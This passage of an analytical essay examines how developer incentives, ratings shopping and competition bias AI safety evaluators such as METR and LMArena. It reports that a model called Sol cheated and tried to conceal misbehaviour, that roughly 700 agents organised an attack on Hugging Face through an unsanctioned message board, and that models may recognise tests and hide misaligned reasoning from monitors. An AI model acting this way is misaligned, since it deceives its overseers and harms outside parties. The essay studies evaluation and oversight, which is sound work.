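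These cases include errors in both directions, but they aren't a fair sample of evaluators' errors. A developer has a reason to investigate a score that is too low, as OpenAI did, but not one that is too high. An evaluator that erred equally often in both directions would therefore still tend to correct more scores upwards than downwards. METR's revision is slightly better evidence about METR than the upward corrections are about ARC Prize or Epoch, because the developers with the best scores had no reason to ask for it.

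OpenAI's edits to its launch page show how easy it is to see a pattern too early. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived versions of the page. Within hours, OpenAI had cut Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 from 87.8% to 78%, a drop of about four problems. Both changes favoured OpenAI, but it had also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a health test. OpenAI later restored the 4.2% and 87.8% figures and kept the higher health scores, so the edits that lasted favour OpenAI much less than those visible on the first evening.

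OpenAI's policy of reporting the best result at any level of reasoning effort is a steadier source of upward bias, because the best of several results will slightly overstate performance even if every run is honest. With the second harness, ARC Prize measured Astra at six levels and got scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. The 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists matches the result at the highest effort, and the 99.9% matches the best of the six.

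### METR and Anthropic on the same risks

Safety judgements can't be checked against known correct answers, but sometimes an evaluator judges the same risk as a developer in the same months, so their judgements can be compared. METR has done this three times with Anthropic's risk reports.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It thought some of Anthropic's conclusions about the models' behaviour and the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident, because Opus 4 could in theory follow simple misaligned impulses without revealing them in its written reasoning. This possibility made METR slightly less confident in its verdict but didn't change it.

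Anthropic made a similar case for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion. Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised the tests and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because people had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

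The third review, in May, came closest to open disagreement. It concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's estimate of "very low" based only on the evidence in the report, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

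In all three reviews, METR was thus more cautious than Anthropic about the evidence but not about the conclusion. METR may be saving its criticism for the reasoning, where it does Anthropic little harm, and granting the verdict that most people will remember. I think it at least as likely that METR and Anthropic started from the same assumption about how dangerous current models are. Redwood Research explicitly stated an assumption of this kind when writing about the reliability of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, saying that models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed.

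Words such as "very low" also hide disagreements. Suppose METR and Anthropic both start with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. Anthropic thinks its evidence is strong enough to cut that tenfold, to about 0.05%, while METR thinks the same evidence is only strong enough to halve it, to about 0.25%. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, but each might reasonably call its own "very low".

These reviews don't allow a comparison with METR's stakes, because all three concern one developer, with which METR works closely. A review of a similar report from a company that gives METR nothing would help. So would more cases like METR's November report on Anthropic, in which METR's numerical estimate of the speed of Anthropic's progress was higher than Anthropic's own.

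Both METR reviews of 2026 also relied on an absence of bad news, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of causing a visible incident in its first six weeks, six quiet weeks would cut the odds that it was dangerous by only a tenth. Problems can stay hidden for much longer than six weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse.

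In that August report Anthropic also raised its own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This might mean that the earlier rating, which METR had largely endorsed, was too generous, but it might equally mean that the newer models are riskier than Opus 4.6. Readers could tell these explanations apart if a developer re-rated the old model under its new standard.

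### Graders that need no access

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade companies mostly from public documents, so developers can't punish either evaluator by withholding a model. Both published grades in July 2025, which makes those editions easy to compare.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
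| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

By the institute's December 2025 edition, OpenAI had drawn level with Anthropic at C+.

The graders assessed whether companies were managing their risks well and had credible plans for much stronger models, while METR assessed whether a particular existing model was likely to cause a catastrophe. A company can be badly prepared for the models of 2028 and still be selling a fairly harmless one today, so the contrast between these seemingly severe marks and METR's "very low" doesn't show that METR is lenient or that the graders are overcautious.

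The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, and both have ties to Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor who co-founded the institute and is reportedly SaferAI's main funder. The rankings fit his financial interest, but Anthropic would also be likely to rank first if it simply published more about its safety work than its competitors do. SaferAI has repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, which is evidence against favouritism. Still, the two graders' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no backer in common.

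The institute ranked Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta, while SaferAI ranked it slightly behind. Neither evaluator has an obvious reason to favour one company over the other, so differences in criteria can change a company's rank even without a financial incentive. A bias towards Anthropic of about the same size would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between evaluators.

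### Stated judgements and later incidents

One judgement in METR's report on Sol looks worse in hindsight. Sol had cheated and tried to conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring had caught some of this, and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR took that as "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. About two weeks later, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

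The attack doesn't refute the whole report. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the evaluation of Sol hadn't covered, and a break-in is weak evidence for or against METR's main conclusion, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR had also warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might only have become better at hiding them, and that pre-release testing can't rule this out.

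Another of METR's judgements from the same period has held up. The *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, repeated METR's finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation. Agents that set up an unsanctioned message board and then organised an attack through it nearly fit that description.

One incident like this should make a reader think it more likely that the evaluator is lenient, but it need not make leniency more likely than accuracy. For example, if such incidents follow 5% of an accurate evaluator's reassuring statements and 10% of a lenient one's, a reader who had put the chance that METR was lenient at 30% should raise it to 46%. Each reassuring statement that nothing contradicts should then lower the estimate slightly, and about thirteen of them would cancel out one incident.

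Low-risk ratings attract little attention unless something goes wrong. One example is METR's judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated research and rogue replication. Anyone who judges evaluators by their famous failures will therefore think them more lenient than they are. Warnings are subject to a similar bias, since critics remember the alarming finding that came to nothing and forget the dull one that was right.

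### Credit ratings before and after the agencies took the blame

Credit rating has a longer record, which shows that the same agencies have erred in both directions. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2014) studied American corporate ratings from 1985 to 2009 and found that average ratings for companies with similar finances fell by three notches, the distance from AAA to AA−. Defaults had declined, so the stricter ratings weren't fully justified.

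Investors seem to have partly corrected for the stricter standards. The companies hit hardest paid lower interest rates than others with the same rating, as if lenders considered them safer than their ratings implied. But these companies also borrowed less, held more cash and grew more slowly, so overcautious ratings can do harm even when some readers allow for the excess caution.

Most of the period this study covers came before the 2008 crisis, so it is weak evidence that agencies became strict because critics had blamed them for the crisis, although people sometimes cite it as such. In the years before 2008, agencies were getting stricter with ordinary companies, but Mathis and colleagues found that they were giving AAA ratings to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities. One general attitude to risk can't explain both trends. The leniency appeared in a booming product that a few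 issuers repeatedly brought to the agencies, which is roughly where theories of ratings inflation would predict it.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) provides a better test of how the threat of blame affects ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased the legal and regulatory penalties that credit rating agencies could face for bad ratings. If agencies had responded by working harder, their ratings should have become more accurate, but the study found no sign of this. Corporate bond ratings fell, and agencies gave more false warnings (low ratings for companies that did not default within a year). Downgrades also became less informative to investors.

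An economic recovery could itself produce some false warnings, because companies that looked weak would survive. The researchers checked for this and concluded that neither the business cycle nor the companies' characteristics explained the result. They also found stronger effects in industries where Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect. That fits Morris's model, in which an adviser suspected of one bias slants its advice the other way.

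The loss of information can be large. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the accurate evaluator flagged 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and 69% of its flags were correct. If fear of blame led it to flag 30% of safe models while catching no more of the dangerous ones, only 43% of its flags would be correct, making them less useful to readers even though the evaluator would look stricter. A more cautious evaluator would normally catch more dangerous models too, but what happened after Dodd-Frank shows that the extra warnings can be mostly noise.

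AI evaluators may now be entering a similar period. If their ratings get harsher after the Hugging Face attack, they may have learnt something about the models, or they may be protecting themselves. Harsher ratings alone won't show which. Better-informed evaluators should rate some models more harshly and others less harshly, while evaluators protecting themselves would rate all of them more harshly.

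### What a test of calibration would need

An evaluator is calibrated if the things it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Testing this requires published probabilities, but the safety judgements above mostly use words such as "low" and "very low", so readers can't measure how accurate they are.

Finding the direction of error also requires outcomes that happen often enough to count. A handful of models can't show whether METR is right when it rates the chance of catastrophe as very low, and the evidence that it was wrong would be actual catastrophes. Milder events would be better tests, such as agents acting outside their instructions during internal use within six months, or outsiders breaking a safeguard within a month of release. If a calibrated evaluator made 50 separate predictions of this kind at 20% each, about 10 should come true, and 18 or more would come true less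 than 1% of the time. Even a few dozen predictions could therefore expose a serious bias.

Calibration does not establish an evaluator's motive. A rating is lenient in the strict sense only if it is more favorable than what the evaluator believed beforehand, so identifying one requires dated estimates from before the developer commented on a draft. METR comes closest to providing these by publishing both its original and its updated reviews of Anthropic's reports. In other cases, the drafts stay private, and confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence behind them.

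Detecting a bias caused by an evaluator's stake also requires ratings in which that stake differs. In the example at the start of this section, an evaluator overstated its partners' models by 8 points more than other models. If its ordinary errors were typically about 10 points in either direction, a researcher would need around 25 partners' models and 25 others for a good chance of detecting the gap. METR lists twelve evaluations done in partnership with a developer and three done without a partnership.

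Those fifteen aren't a random sample either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that limited capacity can delay METR's measurements or lead it to skip some releases. The reason is innocent, but it leaves gaps in the record, and developers add more when they decide which evaluators to invite. A fair sample would have to include models that neither METR nor the developer had chosen.

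Finally, a good warning can look like a false alarm if the developer acts on it. For example, an evaluator might give a model a 40% chance of leaking dangerous instructions, and the developer might then fix the safeguard before release, so the leak never happens. A researcher could check the warning by also testing the unrepaired version, but only the developer has it.

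## Whether competition among evaluators makes ratings more informative

No AI evaluator has a long enough record for readers to measure its bias. If several evaluators rated the same models, readers could at least compare the ratings, and competition might make evaluators more careful. But having more evaluators would also give developers more choice over who rates their models.

Whether competition makes ratings more informative depends largely on what the evaluators are competing for. Epoch AI and Vals AI compete mainly for readers, who can ignore a score that misleads them, so they gain by being more accurate or more interesting. Consulting firms that want a deal like Accenture's compete for developers' contracts. METR, Apollo Research and other safety testers compete for access, because a developer will let in only a few outside teams at a time. Evaluators competing for contracts or access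 have to suit the developer.

### What a certifier without rivals would reveal

The classic argument for competition concerns how much a certifier chooses to disclose. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies a business that inspects products for sellers and decides what to tell buyers. In the settings he considers, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

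Suppose AI models are worth between nothing and $100 million to buyers, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own model's value, and buyers assume that a model without a certificate is worthless. If a monopoly certifier certified every model, buyers would pay the average value, $50 million, for a certified model, so the certifier could charge each developer almost $50 million. If it instead published each model's exact value, only developers whose models were worth more than the fee would pay. Its most profitable fee would then be $50 million, which half of all developers would pay, earning it an average of $25 million per model. The certifier therefore earns almost twice as much by certifying every model, which tells buyers nothing about how much each one is worth.

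A rival could disrupt this arrangement by offering to publish exact values for $20 million. The developer of a $90 million model, who was left with almost nothing under the monopoly, would keep $70 million by switching. As the best models left, the average value of those that stayed would fall, giving more developers a reason to leave. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way, but not that it always will.

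The certifier in this argument chooses how much to reveal but never says anything false, so the argument doesn't apply to leniency in the strict sense. It also fits a business that sells certificates and sets its own disclosure rules, which METR and UK AISI don't do. METR did give a minimal-standard verdict when it judged that OpenAI's Sol fell short of the "Critical" level, but OpenAI had set that level in its own policy, and METR published a good deal of evidence with the verdict. The argument would matter more if one licensed verifier came to dominate a market in which developers had to buy a passing certificate.

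### Two evaluators rating the same model

A second evaluator can also catch the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 200 were dangerous, and the accurate evaluator flagged 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Suppose two such evaluators rate every model, and their errors are independent.

| Verdicts | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
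| Both pass | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |
| One passes, one flags | 36 | 144 | 20% |
| Both flag | 162 | 8 | 95% |

Readers learn much more from two evaluators who agree than from either one alone, but if the two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the reader's estimate remains at the original 20%.

The benefit shrinks quickly if evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose 16 of the 200 dangerous models recognise tests and behave well in all of them. Each evaluator would still miss 20 dangerous models, including those 16. The chance that a model is dangerous after two passes would be about 2.4%, only slightly below the 2.7% after one. Safety evaluators who use similar tests, hire from the same small community and rely on the same developer's tools could easily miss the same dangerous models.

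Some of the best corrections in AI evaluation have come from a second tester's work, such as Epoch AI's retest of o3 and METR's check of another group's coding benchmark. In both cases, the second tester did not need the first's permission to start. Second evaluations of unreleased models are much rarer because the developer has to give both evaluators access.

Rivals also affect whether an evaluator profits from softening a finding. The evaluator in the earlier example could gain $2 million by doing so, at a 3% risk of losing a reputation worth $45 million, which is an expected loss of $1.35 million. A rival testing the same model might double the risk of discovery to 6%. If the rival also took half of the evaluator's surplus, the evaluator's reputation would be worth only $22.5 million, and the expected loss would still be $1.35 million. The expected loss would then exceed the $2 million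 gain only if the risk of discovery rose above 8.9%. The gain may well rise too, because a developer with an alternative can more easily take its business away.

### Readers who choose between advisers

The way readers choose between evaluators could also remove the incentive to report what readers already expect. Hörner and Onuchic found that a judge with some rough evidence of her own can keep an expert honest by favouring the more extreme of two plausible claims.

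Suppose the judge wants to know how often a safeguard fails. Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and her own test is never off by more than 25 points, so she can reject any claim further than that from her result. An impostor who knows nothing passes this check half the time by claiming 50%, but only a quarter of the time by claiming 100%, which gives the impostor a reason to claim a rate near the middle. The judge can remove that advantage by favouring the more extreme claim when both competing claims pass.

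When only one claim survives, the judge learns who the expert is and what the true rate is. A more precise test makes her more likely to end up certain of the truth, although a cruder test reduces her uncertainty more on average.

Hörner and Onuchic apply their model to chatbots and the news media, but it fits AI evaluators only in part. It assumes that both advisers answer the same question and that the judge knows exactly one of them is an expert. The judge also needs her own evidence. A bank comparing two ratings of a released AI model could run a small trial, and a government could ask its own institute. Someone reading about an unreleased model usually has nothing to check the claims against, so believing the more extreme one would reward exaggeration.

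### Ratings shopping among honest evaluators

With more evaluators, a developer also has more ratings to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, show that this can inflate published ratings even if every rater is honest. In their model, the seller of an asset can obtain several ratings and publish only the most favourable, which tends to be too high even though each rating is unbiased.

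When there are two ratings, the higher one exceeds their average by half the distance between them. If each rating has an independent, normally distributed random error with standard deviation s, that distance averages 1.13s, so the higher rating is too high by 0.56s on average. The table extends this to more ratings, for a model whose true score is 70.

| Ratings obtained | Average inflation of the best | Published score if s is 1 point | Published score if s is 8 points |
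|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 70.8 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Honest raters disagree more about complex things, so s is larger for complex assets. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, sellers of simple assets publish all their ratings, because the ratings are nearly identical and buyers pay more when they have more information. Above a certain level of complexity, sellers do better by publishing only the best rating. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but Skreta and Veldkamp argue in a summary on CEPR's website that ratings inflation appeared only later, when mortgage securities had become complex enough to make shopping for ratings profitable. They add that a seller who shops for ratings has a reason to make its assets even more complex, since that widens the range of ratings to choose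 from.

Scoring a model on a set of arithmetic problems is like rating a simple asset, because competent testers will get nearly the same answer. But two honest evaluators could easily disagree widely about the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's research. Safety ratings therefore give developers more room to shop for a favorable result than most capability ratings do.

Readers can correct for shopping if they know how many ratings the developer obtained. With five ratings, they can subtract 1.16s from the best one, which leaves a typical error of about 0.67s, smaller than the error in a single rating. Readers who don't know the number and take the best of five for the only rating will overestimate the model by 1.16s. Those who suspect every developer of shopping will underestimate a model whose developer obtained and published a single rating, which gives that developer a reason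 to shop next time. The summary for CEPR likewise says that shopping can affect prices only when buyers don't know about it.

The same thing happens with verdicts instead of scores. Suppose a developer with a dangerous model can approach five accurate evaluators in turn and publish the first pass it gets. Each evaluator would pass the model 10% of the time, but the chance of getting at least one pass from the five is 41%. In the example of 1,000 models, about 82 of the 200 dangerous ones would pass, as would nearly all of the safe ones. A model that passed would then have a 9.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.7% if each developer got one rating and published it. That is not much better than the 13.3% chance with the single lenient evaluator.

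Ratings shopping doesn't require paying the evaluators, so an evaluator funded entirely by donations could take part without knowing it. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that payment by issuers and shopping can each produce bias on its own, and that dealing with only one is unlikely to be enough.

Selection can also exaggerate danger. If five honest evaluators estimate a risk and newspapers report only the highest estimate, the public will overestimate the risk by 1.16s. Disagreement between evaluators is valuable when readers see every rating, but seeing only a selected one misleads them.

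### Bond ratings and vehicle inspection

Evidence from other markets mostly suggests that competition makes ratings less informative. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's rise as a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings went up, became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well.

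The loss of accuracy matters because higher ratings alone could have meant that the older agencies had been too strict. The result fits the idea that competition makes a reputation worth less, since an agency with a smaller share of future business loses less by damaging its reputation. But Fitch chose where to expand, and if it grew fastest in industries whose bonds were becoming harder to rate, the older agencies' ratings would have become less accurate there anyway.

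There is far more data on vehicle inspection. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The paper argues that competition is especially likely to increase leniency where rules restrict prices, because inspectors then have fewer honest ways to attract customers.

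Drivers want their cars to pass inspection, while most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. Weil expects the same situation with verifiers that developers choose and pay. But an AI evaluator's record gets more press coverage than a local garage's, which should make AI evaluators stricter than garages. Having few customers should make them more lenient. A garage that loses one driver has thousands of others, whereas an AI evaluator that lost OpenAI would lose a large part of its market.

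In both markets the rated party chooses the rater. Neither study therefore shows what happens when raters compete for readers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of ratings shopping in AI comes from the vote-based leaderboard LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model there and made only one public. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

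Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than competitors' models. Cohere would benefit from rules that restrained larger companies, but others can check most of the evidence.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena's operators replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of the same model would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

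But a developer can exploit noise by choosing the best of many scores. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical and each score had been that noisy, the best score would have been about 21 points too high on average. A model with a 21-point lead over another wins only about 53% of votes against it, but that lead can move a model up several places. Bansal and Maini note that people have boasted publicly about differences of 5 to 20 points.

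The two sides disagree about how much a score rises when the best of several tested versions is chosen. One passage of Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of roughly 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 scores is too high by about 2.25 times the standard deviation of the noise in each score, so Arena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. That is plausible because scores get less noisy as votes accumulate. At that level of noise, choosing the best of 27 identical versions would add about 10 points.

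Versions of a model differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is genuine. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and random error in the measured scores does too, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will appear about 28 points better than the average version. Half of that lead comes from higher quality and the rest from luck. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. It also says that the effect of luck disappears as users vote on the released version. If 3,000 early votes overstate a score by 11 points, another 27,000 accurate votes reduce the overstatement to about 1 point. But much of the publicity comes at launch, before those votes arrive.

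A version that wins the most votes may also be the one best suited to Arena's voters. Private testing gives developers more of the voters' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues found that going from one private version to three raised the share of questions they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. However, Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard. Fresh votes can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting Arena's voters, because new voters will like the same things.

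The version of Meta's Llama 4 that scored highly on Arena was customised. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had optimised that version for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes and added the downloadable version to its platform.

When the study appeared, Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed that this reply left out the point he found most interesting. He wrote that if developers can submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, Arena is encouraging them to game the system and hiding useful information about how well they build models. Arena maintains that every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it evaluated 9 unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times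 as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

Arena has changed several rules since then. It originally promised to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* apply a similar label to any model that collected votes before its release, but require only "enough" new votes. A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. LMArena's September 2025 rules made users more likely to see high-scoring models, while the 2026 rules give models a "typically uniform" chance of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading models.

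Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time. The April 2026 rules do neither. A developer can still withdraw a private version without a published score. Arena also does not commit to disclosing how many versions a developer tested, so readers still lack the number they need to correct for shopping.

All of this happened at a single evaluator. A developer can shop for ratings at one evaluator if that evaluator will rate its models many times in private. Rival leaderboards may have made this easier to detect, since a model that did unusually well on one and poorly on the others would have looked suspicious.

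### A simulation of evaluators that charge for submissions

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study what happens when an evaluator sells this kind of service. The simulation contains six developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, a regulator, the news media and one evaluator. Developers, funders and the regulator follow fixed rules in one version, and large language models make their decisions in the other.

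Dave and colleagues represented a captured evaluator by letting developers pay for up to 12 attempts at each round of testing and keep the best score, although the language models could choose no more than 10. Paying developers also received advance information about how new benchmarks would be scored. The researchers then compared market concentration among developers with and without this scheme, using an index that sums the squares of the developers' market shares. The index would be 0.167 for six equal companies and 1 for a monopoly.

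The scheme raised concentration by 0.041 in 30 runs of the rule-based version. If it had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in five. In two runs with language models, concentration fell by 0.029. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. With so little evidence, the two results may differ only by chance.

In both runs with language models, the gap between models' published scores and how well they served customers grew, by 0.011 and 0.008, as best-of-k selection predicts. These increases may understate the effect of selection, because published scores never fall, even in the ordinary version of the simulation. A developer therefore already benefits from its luckiest result so far, whether or not it pays for extra attempts.

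The simulation has only one evaluator, so it can't show whether competition makes ratings more informative. Dave and colleagues say they left out competing evaluators and the effect of an evaluator's track record on readers' trust.

### What AI evaluators compete for today

Evaluators come closest to competing for readers when they rate the capabilities of released models. Epoch AI, Vals AI, ARC Prize and many others can test the same model as soon as anyone can buy access, and they publish the results themselves. Developers still choose which scores to advertise. If five developers had equally good models and luck determined the rankings on 20 benchmarks, each developer would come first on four benchmarks on average and could feature those on its launch page. But readers can look up the other results, which they can't do when an evaluator keeps its results private.

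Competition for readers can also make benchmarks less accurate. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, show with a simple model that private benchmark makers will spend too little on accuracy, because good tests are expensive and their makers can't charge everyone who benefits. Suppose spending $x million on a benchmark creates a total value of $4√x million. Society does best if the maker spends $4 million, but a maker that captures half of the value will spend only $1 million. If two rivals share the readers and each captures a quarter of the value, each will spend $250,000, and readers will get two poor benchmarks instead of one fairly good one. Esposito and Zhang also argue that the problem gets worse as models improve, because only very hard questions can separate the best models, and few experts can write such questions.

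Some publishers of capability ratings also compete for contracts. Scale AI, for example, ranks the models of its own data customers. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a page on Sacra's investment-research site, says that Arena sells developers evaluations based on the same votes as its public leaderboard. The page offers little evidence, but if it is right, Arena needs both readers and developers. Arena may also be moving closer to safety ratings, since its *Product Changelog* announces an "Arena Alignment Index" in October 2026.

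Evaluators who rate the safety of unreleased models compete mainly for access to them. OpenAI gave each of its four outside assessors a different subject, so readers get wider coverage but few second opinions. METR's and Accenture's work at Anthropic may overlap more. Competition for contracts is also growing, through Accenture's deal and laws that would have developers pay licensed verifiers.

Competition for access could lower the quality of the tests. Suppose two equally skilled evaluators want to test a model, but the developer has room for only one. The first insists on 20 working days and the right to publish its findings, while the second will accept five days and let the developer approve the report. A developer that cares mostly about speed and secrecy will choose the second, and the first will have to lower its terms or go without access. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra,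 which would fit this pattern, although there is no evidence that a rival's willingness to accept less time was the reason.

A developer that wants the public to believe an evaluation's result may prefer a stricter evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR access after it had published awkward findings about them. This preference favours well-known evaluators, and a new evaluator that can compete only by offering easier terms will be tempted to do so.

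Evaluators can protect themselves by agreeing on minimum terms. Dave and colleagues mention a proposal for such terms from third-party evaluators, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Such an agreement would probably help the public, because evaluators competing for access undercut one another by accepting less time with the model and weaker rights to publish. In most industries, an agreement among rivals not to undercut one another would hurt the public.

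## Proposed arrangements and the incentives each would change

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum terms of this kind. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a rule from Stosz and colleagues (2025) that nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member directly own its shares. They also want to stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law already bars financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit. A ban on selling advice would still not cover Accenture's main tie to Anthropic, the consulting income Accenture earns from other companies that install Claude.

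Minimum terms remove some of what an evaluator gains by being lenient, but the developer can still choose among the evaluators that accept them. Other proposals change who chooses the evaluator, who pays, or who bears the loss when a rating is wrong. The table lists the likely effect of each proposal if it were adopted alone.

| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Chance of detection | Cost of a false alarm to the evaluator | Who chooses the evaluator | New bias it could bring |
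|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Much lower | Unchanged | Lower | The fund | Towards the administrator's views |
| Payment by users | Lower | Slightly higher | Depends on what users already own | Users | Neglect of harm to outsiders |
| State evaluator | Lower | Unchanged | Depends on whom the public blames | Government | Towards domestic industry, or towards official caution |
| Licensed verifiers | High | Higher if the state checks their work | High | Developer | Towards the easiest licensed standard |
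| Insurer that pays for harm | Low | Matters less | A lost customer | Developer | Neglect of losses beyond the insurer's capital |
| Random re-checks | Unchanged | Higher | Higher if the evidence is weak | Unchanged | Towards what re-checkers expect |
| Public register of evaluations | Lower | Slightly higher | Unchanged | Developer | Fewer or vaguer evaluations |

### Pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each frontier developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year per company. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, and would reassign them after a set period with the same developer. Even at $50 million a year, a developer would contribute $250 million over five years, well below the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation over that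 time.

Under a pooled fund, a developer that disliked a report could no longer withhold the next contract. The evaluator would therefore gain less from leniency and lose less from a false alarm. If it had considered a false alarm as bad as missing a dangerous model, and the fund made a false alarm only a quarter as bad for it, its threshold for flagging a model would fall from a 50% chance of danger to 20%.

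Developers keep some power over a fund they pay into voluntarily. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, gets its money from an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with the board's members, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. An AI fund with five members contributing equally would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left after a harsh report.

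The paper proposes compulsory fees, like those that American public companies pay to support the body that oversees their auditors. A separately governed administrator would collect the money. Evaluators would bid by submitting written test plans, and a committee would judge the quality of the plans before comparing prices. A developer could object to its assigned evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay evaluators as the work reached agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which would probably gain from such a fund.

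The new risk is that a single committee would control most of the work, so an evaluator that disagreed with it about which dangers matter could lose every client at once. Many evaluators already share social circles and opinions with developers' staff, and a committee drawn from the same community could make it harder for outsiders to get work. Koivula and Tlaie would give industry and civil society a say in running the fund, while Kalkar and colleagues would let companies comment on what the work should involve but not vote on who gets it.

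### Why the rated firm keeps paying

Charging the users of ratings would also reduce the developer's influence. Banks and law firms already have reason to buy evaluations of the AI models they plan to install. But a bank can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model, and each bank would prefer that another one paid. Banks also have little reason to pay for tests of harm to people who aren't their customers.

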